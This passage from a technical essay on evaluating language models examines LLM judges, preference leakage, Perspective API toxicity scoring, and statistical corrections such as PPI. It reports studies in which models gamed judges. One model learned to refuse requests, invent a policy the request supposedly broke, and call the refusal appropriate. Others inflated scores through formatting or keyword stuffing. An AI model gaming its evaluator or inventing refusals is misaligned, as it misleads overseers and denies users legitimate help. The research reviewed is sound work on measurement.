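Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that preference leakage is widespread. But every large score comes from a pair that includes Gemini, and the third pair, GPT-4o and Llama, shows almost no leakage. Those two judges may have similar preferences, in which case each would favor the other's student nearly as much as its own. The score measures only how much two judges disagree, so it can't show which of them is closer to human judgment.

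The effect was weaker when the judges were less closely related to the teachers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were from older series. The score also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the teachers only ranked answers for DPO instead of writing them. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' text, although a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart could do so 82% of the time. In a separate test, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the advantage seems to come from style.

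One test did compare GPT-4's judgments with people's, using pairs in which one answer came from a student model of GPT-4. GPT-4's mistakes favored the student. Its error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people preferred the other answer than when they preferred the student's. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. The leaderboard evidence is much weaker. Three Vicuna models with a connection to GPT-4 ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than in human votes, which could easily be chance.

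Preference leakage counts as overfitting only if developers choose the teacher model, or keep the resulting student model, because of the judge's score. Otherwise it is a fixed bias that happens to benefit some systems. Either way, developers who train on the judge's answers will have an advantage on the leaderboard.

### Systems tuned on a judge, then checked by people

A few experiments include human ratings from before and after optimization, as the definition requires. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write instructions for Command R7B, whose weights stayed fixed. The only reward was the score that a judge, Command R+, gave Command R7B's answers. They trained on a public set of questions and ran the final test on MT-Bench.

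| Command R7B on MT-Bench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge used in training (1–10) | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| People, unaware which version they were rating (1–10) | 6.22 | 6.24 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 7.58 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 6.40 | 6.71 |
| Claude Haiku as judge | 9.02 | 9.44 |

The judge's score rose by 0.64 and the human rating by 0.02, so by the definition above the overfitting is 0.62 points. Leaked prompts can't explain it, because the test questions were new, and a fixed bias would have raised both versions' scores equally. There may still have been a small real improvement. With 240 human ratings per version, if ratings vary by about 2.5 points from answer to answer, the true gain could be as large as 0.5, which is still less than the rise in the judge's score. Across all three models, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions fell from 45.9% to 44.2%. The new answers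 had clearer headings and paragraphs, which Alazraki and colleagues think may account for the higher scores.

All three judges that were not used in training also preferred the new version, so a developer who checked the gain with any of them would have concluded that it was real.

The researchers set out to fool the judge, but similar results occur when no one intends to. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model repeatedly revised essays in response to another model's scores. The scores rose while human ratings fell, even though no training took place. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically improved a system's prompt. The judge gave weight to certain keywords, so the program made the system open every explanation with a stock passage full of them, which raised the score without improving the explanations.

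The same paper reports a judge that was itself overfitted. Its developers adjusted its prompt until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 folders of test cases, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories. Agreement on the examples used to tune a judge is weak evidence that it will agree with humans on other examples.

The longest record of this overfitting comes from machine translation, where researchers use learned metrics, trained on human ratings, both to pick the best of many candidate translations and to score the result. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), optimizing for such a metric usually lowered its correlation with human judgment, so that it no longer ranked systems reliably. People still consistently preferred the optimized systems to the baseline, so the improvement was real, but the metric exaggerated it.

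Learned metrics can also score translations as better when people find them worse. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), people rated some translations picked by a single metric, including some from Chinese to English and from English to Swahili, as significantly worse than the system's ordinary output, while other learned metrics rated them as significantly better. People did rate translations picked with several metrics together as better than the ordinary output. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the organizers of the field's main annual competition (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favor systems that use quality metrics to choose among candidates, and said that a human ranking would replace it.

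In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest warning about relying on a second judge. They used gpt-oss-120b as a gold model, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained chat models on the smaller judges' scores. Some judges scored responses directly, while others reasoned in writing first. On a fixed test set, the two kinds agreed with the gold model almost equally well.

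When chat models were trained with judges that gave only a score, the training score rose while the gold score fell, the familiar pattern of overoptimization. With reasoning judges, the gold score rose as well. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that it supposedly violated, and declare the refusal appropriate. The gold model rated these non-answers highly, although its grading prompt already contained a rule against manipulative outputs.

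The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and outranked much stronger models such as o4-mini. Reading the answers revealed the problem, which testing with new prompts and a new judge had not.

These experiments show that optimizing for a judge's score can produce gains that people don't see, even on new prompts and with new judges. None of them re-scored the entries on a public leaderboard, so they don't measure how much of any real system's rank comes from overfitting.

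### What a high correlation leaves out

Defenders of these benchmarks point out that their rankings closely match those from human votes. Across 38 models, length correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Li, Sun and colleagues cite a Spearman correlation of 0.967 between Arena-Hard's ranking and one based on human votes on hard prompts. Such high correlations would be hard to explain if overfitting were severe and common.

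High correlations with human rankings are good evidence that judges can tell strong models from weak ones, but poor evidence that they order the top models correctly, which is what people care about most. Suppose a judge ranks 38 systems exactly as people do, except that it reverses the top eight. The Spearman correlation is still 0.98. If it reverses the top ten, the correlation is 0.96. The correlation stays high because most of the systems are weaker ones whose order was not in doubt.

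Random error has a similar effect. If the true scores on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between true and judged scores is 0.98. Among leading systems whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the correlation is 0.45, and the judge picks the better of two systems one point apart only 64% of the time. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the differences between the leading systems are ten times smaller. When Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models, the correlation between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena was 0.81. This figure isn't strictly comparable with a rank correlation because it was calculated from scores, but a narrower range should produce a lower figure.

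*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company, shows the same thing with real outcomes. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but the model it ranked second came fifth on the real changes. The models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes had almost equal scores.

Adding test questions reduces random error but not a judge's bias. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables, includes a proof that the expected disagreement between two equally large benchmarks shrinks exponentially as they grow, at a rate set by the pair of models hardest to tell apart. The proof assumes that both benchmarks measure the same thing, so it doesn't apply when one is scored by a biased judge and the other by human voters.

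A correlation also describes only the systems compared, and a developer may start tuning on the judge after someone has calculated it. Suppose the judge and people rank 38 systems identically. Adding the constant reply, which the judge ranks first and people rank last, lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.85, which someone would notice. With 199 systems instead of 38, the correlation falls only to 0.97.

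## Toxicity classifiers as both measure and training target

Research on toxic language has some human ratings from before and after a developer tuned a system, which few leaderboards have. These ratings exist for Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that researchers used as a proxy for nearly a decade, both to score language models and to make them score better. Google's Jigsaw unit launched it as a free online service in 2017, and news sites used it to moderate comments. It became the standard measure of toxicity in research. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

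### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its instructions to raters were looser, because either condition was enough for a toxic label. Jigsaw kept much of its training data private but published one large dataset. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini et al., 2021) reports that it contains 1.8 million comments labeled by 8,899 annotators, with at least three annotators for each comment. Each label is the share of annotators who called the comment toxic, so it records minority opinion, but a benchmark that counts only scores above 0.5 as toxic reduces it to a majority vote.

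Researchers disagree about how to read the score. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat it as a probability, because Jigsaw calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw did so on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real collection resembles. If a score of s is correct for that even mixture, and a share π of the texts in some other collection is toxic, then the chance that a text with this score is toxic becomes

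Pr(toxic) = s × π / (s × π + (1 − s) × (1 − π))

A text that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic in the even mixture of toxic and harmless texts, a 50% chance in a collection where one text in ten is toxic, and a 16% chance where one in fifty is. These figures assume that the toxic texts are similar across all three, and that the harmless texts are too.

### From comments to language models

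RealToxicityPrompts uses this comment filter to test language models. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. They cut each sentence in half, had a model write 25 completions of the first half, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and scored the completions with Perspective. The benchmark reports the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts for which at least one completion scored 0.5 or higher. Even for harmless prompts, that share was between 44% and 60% for the five models they tested, which included GPT-3.

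Scoring each prompt by the worst of its 25 completions gives the classifier 25 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts at random, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a flagged completion for 22% of prompts.

Three of the researchers checked Perspective against their own judgment. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 human-written documents and 80% of 100 GPT-2 texts. That difference could be chance with samples this small, but the correlation also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65. The classifier was trained on people's comments and seemed to do worse on the machine-written text that the researchers were about to score with it.

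Developers adopted the test anyway. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, used it to report how the toxicity of completions rises with that of the prompt. It also compared the model's completions with the original human ones, and warned that the human ones look unusually toxic after mild prompts because of how they were sampled for the benchmark. HELM, a public suite of tests for language models, also included RealToxicityPrompts.

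### The detoxification experiments of 2021

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) asked whether a better score on this benchmark meant less toxic text. They tried three ways to make a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic.

A *training filter* removed documents above a certain Perspective score before training. The strictest version used a threshold of 0.05 and kept 22% of the documents. An *output filter* had the model generate up to four completions and returned the first one that a second classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, it returned the lowest-scoring one. The third method, PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), used a small classifier to steer the model's internal states away from toxicity during generation.

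| Method | Toxic prompts with a flagged completion | Harmless prompts with a flagged completion | Rank correlation of Perspective with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% | 0.49 |
| Steering | 76% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Both filters and steering | 8% | 1% | 0.49 |

By the benchmark's measure, the problem was almost solved. The best earlier result for harmless prompts had been 17%.

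For the last column, 49 annotators rated 300 completions per method, with at least three annotators rating each completion. They followed Perspective's rating instructions with small changes, so a different definition of toxicity can't explain much of their disagreement with its scores. The researchers included extra high-scoring texts, because these had become rare, and weighted the averages to compensate.

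Methods with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average human toxicity ratings as well, so human raters confirmed that the methods worked. This outcome is milder than the overoptimization in the gold-model experiments, where the true score eventually fell.

The agreement did not hold for texts that Perspective scored above 0.75. People found far fewer of these toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap grew as the researchers used stronger detoxification methods or combined them. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false alarms. The result for all three methods combined is uncertain because only three samples scored that high. The correlations between Perspective's scores and human ratings also fell with the filters but not with steering, so detoxification doesn't always make the classifier less accurate.

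### Filtering and scoring with the same labels

Welbl and colleagues saw the danger of using one classifier for everything, so they chose a different one for the output filter. But they trained it on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had labeled, and trained the steering classifier on data from a Jigsaw competition. All three methods therefore learned from Jigsaw's labels or from Perspective itself, and were likely to share Perspective's mistakes.

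In this invented example, a model writes 10,000 texts before and after such a treatment:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, and the classifier flags it | 800 | 40 |
| Toxic, but the classifier misses it | 200 | 150 |
| Harmless, but the classifier flags it | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless, and the classifier passes it | 8,910 | 9,750 |

The treatment removes most of the toxic text that the classifier detects, but little of what it misses. False alarms also fall slowly, because they come from ordinary subjects that keep coming up in prompts. The flagged share drops from 8.9% to 1%, and the truly toxic share drops from 10% to 1.9%. Both improve a lot, as in the real experiment, but the proportion of flagged texts that are toxic falls from 90% to 40%. If a developer then eliminated every flagged text, the score would fall to zero, but this would remove 60 harmless texts and 40 toxic ones, and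 leave 150 toxic texts in place.

The real false alarms had a pattern involving the word "gay". It appeared in 4.1% of the completions that Perspective flagged before detoxification and in 30.2% of those it flagged after the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 completions and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

The filters also made the model worse at predicting text, and the decline was larger for some groups than for others. With the strictest training filter, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for text about Hispanic Americans and other minorities than about European Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English typical of white Americans. Perspective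 had flagged 27.9% of the African-American English tweets and 15.4% of the others, so a filter based on it would remove more of the African-American English tweets.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) found the same kind of damage using both automatic measures and human ratings. The paper traced it to accidental patterns in the toxicity datasets that the detoxification methods had exploited.

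The benchmark can't detect this damage, and it can show a difference between groups that human raters don't see. When Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts for the filtered model, Perspective flagged at least one completion for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of the others. Human raters gave the two sets of completions average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

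### Whose judgment the score represents

A classifier that perfectly predicted the ratings of Jigsaw's raters would still be a poor proxy for readers who judge differently. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, collecting five ratings per comment. When Perspective scored a comment as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed that it was. This gap may partly reflect how Jigsaw calibrated the score.

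Calibration can't explain the differences between participants. Other things being equal, participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment toxic. If half of the other participants called a comment toxic, about 62% of LGBTQ+ participants would. People who regularly saw others being harassed were less likely to call a comment toxic, perhaps because they had grown used to it.

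Choosing a separate cutoff for each participant improved Perspective's accuracy by 86% on average, while a separate cutoff for each demographic group improved it by only 22%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals rather than groups. Personal cutoffs could help a social network hide comments that a particular user dislikes. They are less useful to benchmark designers, who usually publish one number and so have to choose whose cutoff to apply.

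In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw tested the effect of raters' identity more directly. They sorted US raters into three pools by self-described identity and had each pool rate the same comments, many of them about those identities. The pools differed significantly in how they rated comments about identity.

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, argue that Perspective's scores reflect majority opinion and so miss harm that mainly minorities notice. They wrote 250 test sentences, most of them designed to trigger errors. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 23% to a remark that a woman would look even better without her dress, and 67% to an excited comment about a surfer that contained the word "freaking". It flagged all 18 harmless sentences that contained swear words. The examples show what kinds of mistakes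 Perspective makes, but not how often it makes them on ordinary text. They also don't prove the argument about minorities, because the three researchers, not members of those minorities, supplied the human scores.

Toxicity scores also depend on language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages, so a model could look more toxic simply for answering in German.

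### When is the classifier good enough?

Many researchers knew about these problems and used Perspective anyway, since it was free and nothing else was clearly better. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) at least tried to measure its error before relying on it to study how often harmless prompts could get toxic replies from chatbots. Three of them labeled 950 prompts and replies, and agreed with Perspective 92.9% of the time. By their majority vote, 53% of the texts Perspective flagged were toxic, and it caught 64% of the toxic ones. They concluded that it was "accurate enough for the sake of our evaluation".

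The 92.9% agreement with the researchers is only slightly higher than the roughly 92% that a classifier would have reached by flagging nothing. Together with the other two figures, it implies that about 73 of the 950 texts were toxic. Perspective flagged roughly 88 texts, of which 47 were toxic, and missed the other 26 toxic texts.

Perspective's overall rate was still close to the human one, 9.2% against 7.7%, because many of its false alarms and misses canceled out. How closely they cancel depends on the mix of texts. Perspective wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the harmless texts in this sample, but it flagged none of the replies that one of the chatbots, DialoGPT, gave to ordinary prompts. The false-alarm rate must therefore vary a lot between sets of texts, so a single rate from a pooled sample doesn't show how large the error could be for any one chatbot.

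Si and colleagues also compared Perspective with other classifiers. It agreed with ToxicBert 96% of the time, but ToxicBert's developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, so the two probably share mistakes. A classifier for unsafe dialogue was a better check, and its results support the study's main finding. Both it and Perspective flagged between 3% and 8% of three chatbots' replies to prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, and less than 1% of their replies to ordinary prompts. The difference is too large and consistent to be explained by errors in Perspective.

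However, the two classifiers ranked the chatbots differently. On the provocative prompts, Perspective flagged DialoGPT more often than the largest version of BlenderBot (8.3% against 6.7%), while the dialogue classifier flagged DialoGPT less often (3.7% against 5.8%). So Perspective was accurate enough to show that the prompts worked, but not to rank the chatbots.

### Scores that changed without notice

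Perspective changed over time, although all of this assumes that it did not. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, for good reasons such as new slurs and known biases, but did not announce every update or let users choose an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts with the service.

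In February 2023, researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman's group had scored before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although their text had not changed. Their paper reports a 49% reduction, but the counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

They then rescored the texts that 37 models had written for HELM. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9%. Although HELM was only about six months old, models added late had been scored with a newer version of Perspective than models added early, so the ranking partly reflected when each model was added.

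This problem was worse in papers on detoxification, because they often copied the scores of older methods from earlier papers. The method UDDIA had an average maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its own paper, but 23.6% when it was rescored only months later. A new method that scores 25% today would therefore look about 8 points better than UDDIA's published figure, even though it is slightly worse when both are scored with the same version of Perspective.

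Rescoring shows that old and new scores aren't comparable, but it doesn't show which are closer to human judgment. Finding that out would require human labels for the texts whose scores changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that authors publish their models' texts with the date of scoring, and rescore older methods' texts instead of copying earlier results. Maintainers of a continuing benchmark should also keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores change, they need to rescore the texts from every earlier model.

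### The end of the service

Rescoring will soon be impossible because Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective after December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and says that users will get no direct help in moving to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter their training data. After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to check the published scores or produce comparable scores for new models. People outside Jigsaw will also be unable to explain Perspective's biases, because Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were or exactly what text they saw. The researchers ask Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines.

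In the meantime they have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive preserves a fixed version for historical comparison, and developers can test a replacement against it. But the archive can't be used to score what a new model writes. Someone could train an imitation of Perspective on the archive, but this would add another proxy, and the imitation would inherit Perspective's biases.

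For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers, whose files anyone can download and keep. They also set out ten requirements for a successor, including a citable version for every result, a clear statement of what it measures, and a score that reflects how far people agree rather than how confident the model is. The successor should also be independent of the systems it evaluates and have several funders, so that no single one can end it. Meta set a precedent for a handover in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, to the non-profit MLCommons. The paper names funding as one of the main obstacles but doesn't estimate what a successor would cost.

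The researchers think none of the existing replacements meets the requirements. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, like Perspective, and has a fixed list of thirteen categories. Users access it through a name that always points to the latest model, so it can also change without their noticing. Open-weight safety models such as Llama Guard take their definition of harm from a prompt. This lets benchmark designers specify what they want to measure, but two benchmarks that use the same model with different prompts are using different proxies.

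A judge model from a closed provider can have most of the problems that Perspective had. A fixed version number prevents silent updates, but the provider can still retire that version, and then nobody can rerun the benchmark. Training and scoring can also be more closely linked than they were with Perspective, because a laboratory may use its own model both to grade answers during training and to judge the finished system. With an open-weight judge and a saved prompt, anyone can rerun the benchmark years later. Developers can still train on the judge's verdicts, though, and publishing the weights makes such training easier.

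## Correcting proxy scores with a small set of human labels

Many of the benchmarks described so far publish the proxy's score as if it were the human one. An evaluator who can afford a few hundred human labels can instead treat the proxy as an inexpensive measurement that may be biased, and use the labels to estimate and correct its error. This works if the labels cover a random sample of the evaluated system's own outputs.

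### Undoing the proxy's mistakes

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same *misclassification correction* for judge models. It needs two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of unacceptable outputs that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If a share θ of outputs is truly unacceptable, the judge flags

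observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 flags 30% of a system's outputs. The true rate of unacceptable outputs is then (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. In a set of 1,000 outputs, 200 would be unacceptable. The judge would flag 180 of those and 120 of the 800 acceptable ones, for a total of 300, or 30%.

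The denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad outputs equally often. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the other numbers. If the evaluator estimates the specificity as 0.83 instead of 0.85, the answer above falls by about 2 points. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.65, the same error would lower the answer by 7 points.

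The formula can also produce an impossible rate. The safety judge that Lin and colleagues checked on 500 responses had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. It flagged only 10.8% of the responses from the defended Qwen2-Audio model, so the corrected rate is −3.4%. The negative rate could be due to sampling error or to a lower false-alarm rate on this model than on the pooled responses.

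### Adding the average human correction

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. As Dorner and colleagues describe it, the proxy scores a large number N of outputs, and people score a small random sample of n that the proxy has also scored. Then

corrected score = average p over the N outputs + average of (h − p) over the n labelled outputs

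If the proxy's average score is 0.80 and human scores average 0.06 lower than the proxy's, the corrected score is 0.74. The 0.06 correction estimates the proxy's bias for this particular system, so the method stays unbiased even if someone has optimized the system against the proxy.

The interval around the result has to allow for both samples. The variance of the corrected score is

Var(p)/N + Var(h − p)/n

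and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. Suppose the proxy has scored 10,000 outputs, and people have labelled another 200 as follows:

| | Proxy passes | Proxy fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 144 | 8 |
| People fail | 20 | 28 |

The interval is then ±5.2 points. More proxy scores would hardly narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

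A bad proxy can make this estimate worse than the human labels alone. If the proxy passed outputs by tossing a coin, the interval would widen to 9.2 points, against 5.9 for the labels without any proxy. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the proxy a weight λ:

corrected score = average h over the n + λ × (average p over the N − average p over the n)

In the example, people passed 76% of the labelled outputs. The proxy passed 82% of them but only 80% of the larger set, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly better than usual. With λ at 1, the formula takes the full 2 points off the human average. With λ at 0, it ignores the proxy. The weight that minimizes the variance is

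λ = Cov(h, p) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(p))

or 0.64 here. With the best weight, the variance is never higher than with human labels alone. In practice the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same labels, so the guarantee is only approximate in small samples.

The misclassification correction turns out to be the same formula with λ = 1/J, or 1.88 in this example. It therefore overreacts to the 2-point difference:

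| Method | Share acceptable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proxy score | 80.0% | ± 0.8 |
| 200 human labels alone | 76.0% | ± 5.9 |
| Misclassification correction | 72.2% | ± 8.2 |
| PPI, λ = 1 | 74.0% | ± 5.2 |
| PPI, best λ | 74.7% | ± 4.8 |

The raw score's interval is by far the narrowest only because it does not account for the proxy's bias. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found PPI++ more efficient than the misclassification correction, especially with poor judges.

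### The most a proxy can save

In the example, the best PPI estimate is about as precise as 300 human labels would be without a proxy, so the proxy has added the equivalent of 100 labels. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on this gain. If ρ is the correlation between human and proxy verdicts on the system's outputs, a proxy can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

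however many outputs it scores. That is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5, 2.0 for 0.7 and 5.3 for 0.9. For yes/no verdicts on randomly chosen outputs, no other unbiased method that uses only the two sets of verdicts can beat PPI with the best weight.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 labelled searches the standard error was 4.45 points, and adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50. Those judgments cost $946 and reduced the error as much as about 19 more labelled searches would have. The cheaper Claude 3 Haiku added the equivalent of 10 for $79. Judging 3,000 searches, or 100 per labelled one, gave nearly the same precision as judging 60,000.

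Dorner and colleagues' main theorem concerns strong systems. Let b be the share of a system's outputs that people accept. If the judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs but on no more than a share b, the multiplier can't exceed 2.

To see why, convert each judge verdict into the probability r that people accept an output with that verdict. The average squared error of this prediction is r(1 − r). If we replaced the prediction with a random verdict that accepts with probability r, it would disagree with people at a rate of 2r(1 − r), exactly twice the squared error. Dorner and colleagues show that these random verdicts must also disagree with people on at least a share 1 − b of outputs, so the squared error is at least (1 − b)/2. Human verdicts have a variance of b(1 − b). The share of that variance the judge leaves unexplained, 1 − ρ², is therefore at least

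((1 − b)/2) / (b(1 − b)) = 1/(2b)

and the multiplier is at most 2b, which can't be more than 2.

For example, if people accept 90 of a system's 100 outputs and the judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100, then at best the judge fails all 10 bad outputs and 10 good ones. Half of the outputs it fails are therefore good, and the multiplier is 1.8. For a system that people accept 80% of the time, an evaluator needs about 680 human labels to measure that rate to within 3 percentage points. A judge that agrees with people no more than 80% of the time can reduce this to 430 at best.

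The saving can be much smaller. If the system is right on every yes/no question that the judge gets right, as in the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the multiplier is at most 1.125. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving. The proxy that randomly called 90% of responses safe agreed with people 82% of the time, but it saves no labels because its correlation with their labels is zero.

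Real benchmarks gave similar results. On MMLU, the multiplier stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge and expert votes as ground truth, it came close to 2 for some of the six systems but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts raised the multiplier on MMLU, but not above 2 for a system stronger than the judge. The models are old, but the theorem depends only on how often the judge errs compared with how often the system fails.

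### Ways around the limit

A judge can save more human labels when grading is easier than the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, Dorner and colleagues' limit on the savings rises from a factor of 2 to 4. If it makes a tenth as many, the limit rises to 20. A judge can also save more labels on weak systems, such as cheap models, because a good judge makes fewer mistakes than they do.

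This exception often doesn't apply to safety benchmarks, even when grading is easy. If 99% of a system's answers are safe, a judge must agree with people on more than 99% of them before it can exceed the limit of 2. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe, and a judge flags 300 answers, including 90 of the unsafe ones. The judge agrees with people on 97.8% of answers, but adding its scores to a random sample of human labels helps less than having 1.4 times as many labels would.

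The limit assumes random sampling, so the evaluator can also improve the estimate by choosing which answers to label. In this example, labelling 150 flagged and 150 unflagged answers, then weighting each group by its true size, gives an estimate with about a quarter of the variance of one from 300 random labels. But the 150 unflagged answers will usually include no unsafe ones, a result compatible with up to 2% of unflagged answers being unsafe, when the real figure is 0.1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take labelling about 3,000 unflagged answers and finding none unsafe.

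Applying PPI separately to each subject in a test helps less. When Dorner and colleagues did this for MMLU's 57 subjects, with Claude judging the weaker GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded 2 in only six.

A judge may also be informative on some outputs and misleading on others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a proxy rises with the true value in one half of the data and falls in the other. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ gives the proxy no weight. Using the proxy only in the half where it rises reduces the variance by up to 16%. However, the evaluator has to find the useful region from limited labels, and mistakes reduce the gain.

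### Error rates borrowed from another system

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them avoids the expense of labelling every new system. Chungpa Lee and colleagues showed that the misclassification correction remains valid on new data if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. This allows the share of correct answers to change, but not the kinds of mistakes a system makes or its writing style.

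The earlier judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 on system A, whose true failure rate is 20%. System B fails only 15% of the time, but it writes about touchier subjects, and the judge's specificity on its answers is 0.75. The judge flags 30% of A's answers and 35% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 20% for A and 26% for B. The raw scores wrongly put A ahead by 5 points, and the correction widens that gap to 6.

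Borrowed error rates can never put such a pair in the right order. The correction subtracts the same number from both flagged rates and divides both by the same J, so

corrected gap = raw gap / J

Fiedler found this failure in real data, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points, with positive numbers favoring Gemma and 95% intervals in brackets:

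| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Misclassification correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Misclassification correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

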